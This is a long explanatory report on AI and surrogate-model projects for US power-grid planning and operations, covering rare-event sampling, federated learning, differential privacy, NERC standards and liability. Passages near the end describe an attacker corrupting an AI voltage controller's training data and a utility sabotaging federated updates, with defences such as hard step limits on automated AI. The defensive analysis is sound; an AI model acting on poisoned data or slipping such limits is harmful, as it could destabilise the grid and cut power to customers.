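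The Arizona State team aims to cut the computing time for a result of the same quality by 60%, improve the quality of results by 50% in the same computing time, and make results 30% more robust across repeated trials. A 60% cut would make the work 2.5 times as fast, far less than the 20 to 100 times that DOE wants for grid decisions. This lower target may be realistic, because planners will still have to run the slow model on the selected scenarios. The other two targets are harder to judge without knowing how the team will measure quality and robustness.

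### Extreme wind in Kentucky

The University of Kentucky project covers a single hazard, wind, in much more detail. Sean Bailey, a mechanical engineer, leads a team that will turn large-scale weather forecasts into local wind predictions that account for hills, vegetation and buildings. According to the University of Kentucky (2026), the team will train its model on existing weather databases and new high-resolution atmospheric simulations.

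Local detail matters because the force of wind on a tower or pole rises with the square of the wind speed:

F = ½ ρ C A v²

Here ρ is the density of the air, A is the area facing the wind, C depends on the object's shape, and v is the wind speed. If a regional forecast gives 25 metres per second but a ridge accelerates the wind to 35, the force is almost twice what it would be at the forecast speed.

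The effect on a whole line can be even larger. Suppose a line has 200 towers, and a storm gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing. If the towers fail independently, the line has a 2% chance of losing at least one. If stronger local winds raise each tower's chance to 1 in 1,000, the line's chance rises to 18%.

The project is part of the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE)'s fluid-flow topic, in an area for AI models that follow physical laws. These models can learn from sparse or noisy data, which is useful because there are few weather stations where the strongest gusts occur. DOE asked applicants in this topic to name at least two energy uses for their models and to confirm that they could get the data within 30 days.

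Bailey's team aims to identify the places most exposed to extreme wind. A utility would still have to work out which towers and poles would break and which customers would lose power. PNNL's *Framework for Optimizing Reliable Energy Systems and Infrastructure Given High-Uncertainty Trajectories (FORESIGHT)* describes work that could use such predictions, because it combines the probable effects of extreme events on grid equipment with planning and financial analysis.

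### How to measure a rare event

Planners care most about failures that almost never happen, and plain random sampling is a slow way to study them. If a failure has probability p, the standard error of an estimate from N random runs, as a share of p, is

√[(1 − p) / (pN)]

For a 1-in-1,000 failure and a standard error of 10%, N has to be

0.999 / (0.001 × 0.1²) = 99,900

or about 100,000 runs, of which only about 100 will show a failure. At ten minutes a run, this would take almost two years on one computer. A surrogate that needs a tenth of a second would finish in under three hours.

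Targeted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, reduces the number of runs instead. Suppose that shortages happen only in years of extreme heat, which make up 2% of all years, and in 5% of those. The overall chance is still 1 in 1,000. A planner who simulates only hot years needs about 1,900 runs for the same precision, and would see about 95 shortages. Because hot years are 2% of all years, the planner multiplies the result by 0.02:

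0.02 × 95 / 1,900 = 0.001

The study now takes about 13 days with the slow model. But the planner had to know beforehand that heat causes the shortages. If another 0.05% of years have a shortage without extreme heat, the study will include none of them, and the planner will estimate 0.1% when the true figure is 0.15%. A careful planner would therefore use some of the runs to simulate ordinary years.

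When nobody knows the dangerous conditions in advance, a computer can search for them in stages. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of random cases, keeps the worst few, samples more like them, and repeats. A final batch gives the estimate, with each case weighted to correct for how much the search changed its chance of being sampled. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes related methods that look for the most likely route to a rare failure.

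*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) combines the cross-entropy method with a fast surrogate to study a common fault in which one of a line's three phases disconnects for a fraction of a second and then reconnects. Usually nothing else happens, but in rare cases the disturbance leaves a distant transformer overloaded. A detailed simulation of a 240-bus model of the western US grid takes about half a minute of computing for each simulated second, so 100,000 ten-second simulations would take nearly a year.

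Their surrogate is a simplified set of equations with two adjustable numbers, which they fitted to detailed simulations. The fitted equations came substantially closer to the detailed results than the same equations with standard values, even for faults on lines not used in the fitting. The search then lists the equipment that each of 329 possible line faults might overload. The work was done with advice from Israel's grid operator and is meant for control rooms, but planners face the same problem of rare failures and slow simulations.

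### Uncertainty about the world and errors in the model

A planner doesn't know how many data centres will open by 2036, and a better neural network won't change that. A surrogate model also adds its own errors, which more training data or exact calculations can reduce. If a report combines uncertainty about demand and model error in a single range, the planner can't tell whether to prepare for more scenarios or improve the model.

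As with control-room alarms, even a small error rate matters a great deal when the event is rare. Suppose that the true chance of a shortage is 0.1%. A surrogate catches 90% of the real shortages but also reports a shortage in 0.2% of the futures that are safe. The estimate it gives is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.2% × 99.9% ≈ 0.29%

This is almost three times the true figure, even though the model is right 99.8% of the time. Running it on 10 million futures would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

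Rerunning the flagged futures in the exact model would remove the false alarms but not find the shortages that the surrogate missed.

A method called multilevel Monte Carlo corrects the average without finding every mistake. It uses the identity

average of exact results = average of surrogate results + average of (exact − surrogate)

A surrogate might predict an average of 2.0 hours of shortage a year over 100,000 simulated years. If the exact model is run on a random sample of 500 of those years and averages 0.3 hours less than the surrogate does for the same years, the corrected estimate is 1.7 hours. A poor surrogate makes the corrected estimate less precise but does not bias it.

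Zhang and Tindemans (2025), in *MLMC-based Resource Adequacy Assessment with Active Learning Trained Surrogate Models*, tested a surrogate model on a small system with wind turbines, 12 conventional generators and 27 storage units. In about 2,000 seconds, the exact model alone estimated 1.753 hours of shortage a year, give or take 0.146. Adding the surrogate gave an estimate of 1.739 hours, give or take 0.028, in the same simulation time, plus 73 seconds to train the surrogate. By their measure of speed, which compares precision for a given simulation time, the surrogate made the calculation 17 times as fast.

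They also saved training time by choosing which days to simulate exactly. Their surrogate, a random forest, averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. In each round, they ran the exact model on the 91 days for which the trees' predictions varied most. After 20 rounds, the surrogate, trained on 2,550 days, worked better than one trained on 14,600 random days.

The test treated the whole system as a single point with no power lines, so it could not include shortages caused by transmission bottlenecks. A regional planning model would take much longer to run exactly, which would make a good surrogate more valuable but also increase the computing needed to train it.

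The MIT-led Genesis project on grid uncertainty aims to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It will use AI to generate weather and demand scenarios, reduce them to a manageable number while preserving the risks, and feed them into a detailed model for deciding what to build. Its case studies are New England, where gas shortages can limit power plants in winter, and Texas. The advisers include both regions' grid operators, the utility National Grid, the insurer Liberty Mutual and the risk-data company Verisk.

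The MIT team plans to measure the uncertainty with conformal prediction, which sets a model's margin of error from its past mistakes. If a surrogate's estimates of peak demand were within 50 megawatts of the exact result in 90% of test cases, a planner would give each new estimate a margin of 50 megawatts on either side. The exact result should then fall inside that range about 90% of the time, if the new cases resemble the test cases. A margin based on mild summers could be far too narrow for a record heat wave.

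### Extremes outside the training data

AI models that learn from the past may fail in the conditions that planners most need to study. Random forests, for example, average results from their training data, so they can't predict a shortage worse than the worst one in that data.

Research on landslides gives an idea of how large the error can be. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) reports a test in which a simple surrogate trained on 1,000 random examples of a slope estimated the chance of collapse at 1.6 in 1,000. Targeted sampling with a more detailed model gave 0.91 in 1,000, with a range of 0.65 to 1.2. When 300 examples chosen by targeted sampling were added to the surrogate's training data, its estimate fell to 0.67 in 1,000, near the bottom of that range. The first surrogate overestimated the risk, but another could just as easily underestimate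 it, for a slope or a power grid.

The result supports the main reply to the objection, which is that training data doesn't have to come from the past. A team can simulate a heat wave three degrees hotter than any on record, calculate its effects with the exact model, and add the results to the training set. Bailey's team is creating new simulations of extreme wind for a similar reason. AI that generates weather scenarios helps less if it was trained only on historical weather, because it may rarely produce anything outside the range of past weather.

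Planners can also stress-test the grid against an extreme event without estimating how likely the event is. If the grid fails in a plausible heat wave and a cheap upgrade would prevent the failure, the upgrade may be worth building whether the heat wave comes once in 50 years or once in 200. Planners can run a few such tests on the exact model, so the surrogate's limits don't affect the results.

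None of these remedies helps if the exact model leaves out the cause of the failure. Capacity expansion models usually don't calculate voltages, so neither they nor their emulators could have revealed the voltage problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal. The scenarios an emulator selects therefore need further checks in software that calculates voltages.

Assuming that power plants fail independently can cause the same trouble. If each of 12 plants is out of service 10% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that at least eight are out at once is about 1 in 300,000. If a deep freeze raises each plant's chance of failure to 60% in one hour out of 10,000, the chance of losing at least eight rises to about 1 in 21,000, or 14 times as high, although each plant's average reliability barely changes.

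Planners could have known before 2021 that a freeze can disable power plants and gas wells in Texas, because one in February 2011 had done so and led to rolling blackouts. A planner who used only each plant's average failure rate would have missed that risk, however many scenarios the computer searched.

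## Grid data, testing and responsibility for errors

Researchers can build most of these tools with public data and a large computer. To get one into daily use, they also need a utility's confidential data and months of its engineers' time, and the utility has to be willing to answer for the tool's mistakes.

### Access to real grid data

A detailed model of a real grid shows which substations matter most, so utilities keep it secret. In January, NERC (2026) published a roadmap for its cybersecurity standards with a list of risks to the grid. In one scenario, an attacker uses a fake email to steal diagrams and model data from an engineer at a regional control centre. Months later, gunmen fire on critical equipment identified from the stolen data.

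Utilities have commercial reasons for secrecy too. A trader who knew which lines would be full next week could profit, and a data-centre developer doesn't want rivals to see its plans. According to Berkeley Lab, utilities can be reluctant to share even information about cyberattacks, because it might expose customers or business secrets or affect national security.

Many research teams therefore use synthetic grids. To build one, engineers place imaginary substations based on public data about population and power plants. They then add lines until the network's power flow has a sensible solution and features such as line length resemble those of real grids. The 2,000-bus Texas grid on which researchers tested GENCO and GridSFM is synthetic.

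Anyone can publish results from a synthetic grid, and other teams can check them, but such grids are tidier than real ones. A utility's model may contain outdated line limits, equipment listed under two names and undocumented local operating rules. A surrogate model trained only on synthetic grids has no examples of these problems in its training data, which is one reason to take GENCO's disappointing result on Quebec's real grid seriously.

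A team can also ask for restricted access, either by signing a confidentiality agreement to receive the utility's real model or by sending its software for the utility's staff to run. The results are more convincing to that utility but harder for outsiders to check. Lawyers can take months to negotiate the agreement, which is a large part of a nine-month project. DOE requires most grid teams to include a partner with real data, but the team and its partner still have to agree on the terms of access.

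### How federated learning works

With federated learning, several utilities can train one model without handing over their data. In *Keeping Data Private While Learning Together* (Kim, 2025), a talk at a workshop on grid foundation models, Kibaek Kim of Argonne National Laboratory proposed it for grid operators and utilities that cannot share raw data. The usual procedure is:

1. A central server sends every utility the same copy of the model.
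2. Each utility trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each utility sends back only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
4. The server averages the changes, counting utilities with more data more heavily, and updates the shared model.
5. The server sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats.

The update in step 4 is

w_new = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where w is a weight, Δₖ is the change from utility k, nₖ is its number of training cases and n is the total. Take three utilities with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 cases, whose training changes a weight by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.1. The shared weight changes by

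0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = +0.02

The shared model changes very little to suit the smallest utility's grid. The utility can train its copy further afterwards, but may gain little from the shared model if its grid is very unusual.

The changes can also reveal the data. In a model with two weights, prediction = wx + b, training on a single case changes w by x times as much as it changes b. If x is a load of 440 MW, the server can divide the change in w by the change in b to get 440, even though the utility never sent that number. Recovering data is harder with large models trained on many cases, but researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates of image-recognition networks.

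One remedy is to hide each utility's changes inside the total. If one utility adds a secret random number to its change and another subtracts the same number, the server gets the right sum but cannot recover either change.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) worked on these methods before the July awards. It belonged to an earlier Genesis-related team on trustworthy AI for grid operations, whose work included federated learning with utilities and industry. NLR researchers also wrote *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, on customer-owned equipment at the edge of the grid. Phones already used federated learning to improve auto-complete, but few researchers had asked whether it was practical for the grid. Home batteries and solar panels are more like phones than utilities are, because they are numerous and fairly similar, while a transmission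 model has to learn from a few utilities with very different networks.

DOE is also trying federated learning on foundation models. ALCF's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Foundation Models* describes a project to train them across several of DOE's largest supercomputers without collecting the data in one place. The project's uses include grid operations and medical research. DOE's *GridFM* (2025) lists secure data sharing among the main challenges for grid foundation models.

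### How differential privacy costs accuracy

Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any single record from a result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A noisy calculation M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.11 when ε is 0.1, and by at most 2.72 when ε is 1.

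Consider a utility that wants to publish the average demand of homes on a local line. It first caps each home's figure at 10 kilowatts (kW), so that changing one home among n can move the average by no more than 10/n kW. It then adds random noise with an average size of

10 / (n × ε) kW

| Homes on the line | Average noise, ε = 1 | Average noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 kW | 0.1 kW |
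| 20 | 0.5 kW | 5 kW |

Differential privacy works best on large groups, because the noise it adds to an average is smaller for them. If the true average is 2 kW, noise of 0.1 kW is a tolerable 5% error, but noise of 5 kW makes the figure useless.

In federated learning, each participant caps the size of its changes to the model, and either the participant or the server adds the noise. A phone company can spread the noise over a million users. If ten utilities each want to hide their whole contribution to the average, they need noise 100,000 times as large for the same ε. Protecting individual customers or pieces of equipment would work better for them. Each training round also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which guarantees almost no privacy. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but longer training still means weaker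 privacy or more noise.

A utility can also add noise to the grid model itself before sharing it. PNNL (2026) built this into its Grid Kitchen software for models of local distribution lines. The software sorts a model's properties by type and sensitivity and sets the noise for each. The owner can then measure how much less useful the noise has made the model before sharing it.

That check matters because a small change can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose two parallel lines carry 100 MW between them, and line 1's impedance (its opposition to current) is half of line 2's. Line 1 then carries 66.7 MW, which is over its limit of 65 MW. If noise raises line 1's impedance by 20% in the shared model, its calculated flow falls to 62.5 MW and the study no longer shows an overload.

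An earlier PNNL review of federated learning, differential privacy and two cryptographic methods warns that these techniques are not meant to provide perfect secrecy and should not be equated with cybersecurity measures. A model that accurately predicts which outages would overload New York's grid also shows its users where that grid is weak, even if nobody can extract training records from it. Utilities will therefore need to control who can use the model as well as who can see the data.

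### From past events to automatic control

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five needs PJM must meet before it can deploy and sustain AI. PJM expects that realising the technology's full potential will take time. A cautious utility would give a new tool more influence only as it gathers more evidence that the tool works.

Testing can start by replaying past events. The tool receives old readings in the order they arrived, and engineers compare its advice with what happened next. It must not have trained on those events or receive information that operators learned only later. Even a perfect score may prove little, because serious events are rare. If a tool catches all 12 emergencies in a utility's records, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The records also can't show what would have happened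 if operators had acted differently, so engineers need a simulator to test the tool's alternatives.

Next, the tool can run on live data alongside the existing software, with its results hidden from operators. At one result every five minutes, it produces 25,920 results in 90 days. If 0.5% disagree with the existing software, engineers have a manageable 130 or so cases to investigate. But they would learn little from 90 days in spring about how the tool performs in a January freeze. A full-year test would cover every season once and would take longer than a Phase I project.

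If the tool does well, the utility can show its advice to operators, starting with decisions that can wait until the next day. The utility should watch for operators relying on the tool too much, and decide in advance what would end the trial, such as the tool missing one overload that the existing software caught.

An AI that acts automatically needs fixed limits that it cannot change. Many transformers adjust voltage in small steps. A separate, simple program could let the AI move a transformer at most one step every ten minutes within a set range, and return control to the ordinary equipment if readings stop arriving. The AI could then make a mistake without causing large or rapid voltage swings.

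In the RFA, DOE asked for foundation models that improve themselves and continuously adapt, but each new version of a model needs testing again. If a model changes every week, the version in the control room is no longer the one that passed the tests. A utility could avoid this by freezing the version in use while a newer copy learns and runs in the background.

### What the standards require

NERC has no mandatory reliability standard written specifically for AI, but its existing standards apply whatever software an operator uses. Transmission operators must assess the condition of the grid at least every 30 minutes, act when it exceeds its limits, and staff their control rooms with certified people. An operator could use AI to help with the assessment, but would still be responsible for completing it on time if the model failed.

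The cybersecurity rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which FERC approves. FERC describes them in a June notice as results-based. They don't prescribe a technology, and each company decides how best to comply.

These rules cover equipment and software whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and sort the systems they belong to into high, medium and low impact. They could apply to an AI tool that operators rely on to prevent overloads, but normally wouldn't apply to one that studies the grid of 2036. Utilities must control access to high- and medium-impact systems, watch for intruders, manage security updates and document changes. They must also test many changes to high-impact systems before installing them. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as such a change if the rest of the software stays the same.

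The rules also protect information about the control systems themselves. Texas RE enforces NERC standards in most of Texas. Its *Grid Transformation* names two CIP standards that apply when a utility puts such information in the cloud, one on handling it securely and the other on who can access it. DOE wants operations tools to use recordings of traffic on grid control networks, and these standards would probably cover those recordings.

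Cloud computing is a particular difficulty because many large AI models run only in their developers' data centres. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that the CIP standards effectively rule out three cloud activities for high- and medium-impact systems, although no requirement specifically forbids them. This leaves companies with fewer security services to choose from. NERC lists this kind of "regulatory lag" as a separate risk. In its example, a utility drops a cloud security tool while waiting for guidance, and an intruder stays undetected on a large company's network for more than 200 days.

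Some Genesis projects are largely outside these rules. Federal reliability law does not apply in Alaska, so AURORA-AI's partner in Cordova does not have to meet NERC's standards. The standards also do not cover most local distribution networks, the subject of the Electric Power Research Institute's project. Those teams can move faster, but they will produce less evidence that a tool can satisfy the rules for a large control room.

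### NERC's position on AI in 2025 and 2026

NERC has treated AI tools as a modest risk so far. It called for guidance on the use of AI and the cloud in its 2023 risk report, according to the American Public Power Association. AI tools are not among the six themes Utility Dive lists from NERC's 2025 report, which include large new loads and increasingly complex security. However, NERC's regional partner in Texas added AI to its own list of risks that year, according to RTO Insider (2025).

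*CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a NERC presentation, reports how the industry ranked 34 security risks when NERC asked in July 2025. Supply chains came first, attacks on cloud systems eighth, attacks on AI tools 18th and stolen grid information 19th. The ranking is rough because only 88 responses came in, 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks, and the scores were close together. Few utilities had AI in their control rooms at the time, so attacks on AI tools may have ranked low more because the tools were little used than because they were safe.

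NERC's roadmap recommended no standard specifically for AI. It prioritized more basic measures, such as requiring more than a password for remote access to low-impact systems. Its most important recommendation for AI was to give high priority to a project on third-party cloud services. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the resulting proposal, a parallel "100-series" of more flexible standards for cloud and outside services. Buchanan reported in July that the project team was meeting monthly and would take informal comments until 21 August. Formal votes and FERC's approval come after that, so utilities that buy AI tools now have to plan around the existing rules.

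### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

If an operator followed an AI tool's recommendation to switch off a line and 50,000 customers lost power, NERC would investigate the utility or grid operator. NERC registers the companies responsible for each reliability function, and they remain responsible even if the error began in someone else's software. Federal penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, but a software firm that isn't registered doesn't face them.

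The utility could try to recover its losses from the vendor, but software contracts often limit damages to roughly what the customer has paid. A utility that pays $500,000 a year for a tool might recover only that much of a $20 million loss. State regulators would then decide whether the utility had acted prudently. If it had, customers could pay some of the remaining cost through their bills. If it had skipped the trial period or ignored earlier errors, its shareholders might have to pay.

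If an operator rejects a correct warning and a blackout follows, the operator could also be blamed, because the tool's log will contain the warning. Operators who fear this may accept advice they doubt. A utility can reduce that pressure with a written rule that operators may reject advice whenever conventional software does not support it.

### Manipulated data and outside vendors

An AI tool can give bad advice because someone has tampered with its data. NERC's roadmap describes an attacker who corrupts the training data of an automatic voltage control system. The system then moves transformer settings up and down until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power. The fixed limit of one step every ten minutes would make that attack much less harmful.

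Attackers could also alter live readings. A state estimator flags many single errors, but several false readings that agree with one another are harder to spot. Utilities can check readings against independent sensors and reject changes that are physically impossible. They can also protect data in transit. According to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*, a standard that took effect on 1 July protects real-time data sent between control centres from disclosure, alteration and loss. But NERC warns that the standard leaves out the links from power plants and substations to control centres, where older equipment often sends data without encryption.

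Federated learning makes corrupted data harder to find because the server cannot inspect the data. In the earlier example, if the smallest utility's change were +50 instead of +0.5, the shared weight would rise by 4.97 instead of 0.02. Capping every change at 1 would reduce the increase to 0.07. The cap that helps protect privacy also limits sabotage, though an attacker could still shift the model slightly in every round.

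An outside vendor may also raise its price, close down, suffer an outage or replace the model with one that behaves differently. If several grid operators use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Five unrelated tools that each fail in 1% of storms would all fail together about once in 10 billion storms, but five copies of one tool could all fail in one storm out of 100. A utility can protect itself by keeping its conventional software in working order and negotiating advance notice of changes, access to logs and the right to stay on a tested version. NERC plans guidance on how to check vendors' security claims.

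### The case for public test sites

DOE gives utilities' caution as one reason for public test sites. In the RFA, it also says that technology companies may lack realistic places to test equipment and software that control the grid. In its 2026–2030 strategy, CESER, DOE's energy cybersecurity office, also plans to expand a test facility for AI.

Utilities' caution makes financial sense. In a hypothetical case, an AI tool saves $2 million a year, and regulators pass 90% of that to customers, leaving the utility $200,000. If the tool has a 1% chance each year of causing an outage that costs the utility $50 million, the expected annual loss is $500,000, so the utility rejects the tool. If tests at a public site helped the developer reduce that chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would fall to $100,000 and the utility would have a reason to buy the tool. Customers would receive most of the benefit,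 which is a good argument for publicly funding the tests.

A test site cannot replace a trial on the utility's own grid, because it won't have that utility's data errors, tired night-shift staff or local rules.

### Criticism of the programme's design

Besides calling for fewer challenges, IFP argued before the July awards that DOE had to decide whether its priority was solving them or building a shared platform for all of science. It acknowledged that cutting the list would be politically difficult, since laboratories that lost out could turn to their members of Congress. It also urged DOE to ask what each new AI model would add to what private companies already build. GridFM adds a fair amount, because its software is open and few private companies could bring so many utilities together.

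IFP wanted Congress to require measurable goals and a clear spending plan before adding money, and then to hold DOE to them. The grid challenge's progress and spending would be hard to judge, because its targets have no baseline and DOE hasn't published the budgets of the individual July projects.

In Nextgov's *The hidden infrastructure challenge of the Genesis Mission*, Deep Grewal argued that the 270-day deadline for the shared platform encourages teams to add AI to existing systems and prove something narrow, instead of fixing slow storage and security controls that are added too late. Grewal works for MinIO, which sells data storage, so the argument suits the company's business. But Scott Godwin of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who is inside the programme, described a similar tension. He told a conference in January that the question was "how you move fast without compromising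 trust", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). His laboratory alone has more than 500 separate computing environments, with different staff and procedures.

Phase I's nine months constrain grid tools more than the platform's deadline does. DOE could reasonably argue that a short trial is a cheap way to drop weak ideas, and that Phase II's three years leave time to run a tool alongside existing software for a full year. Because DOE can tie payments to milestones, it could withhold the last payment to a control-room project until the project completes that year and publishes the tool's errors.
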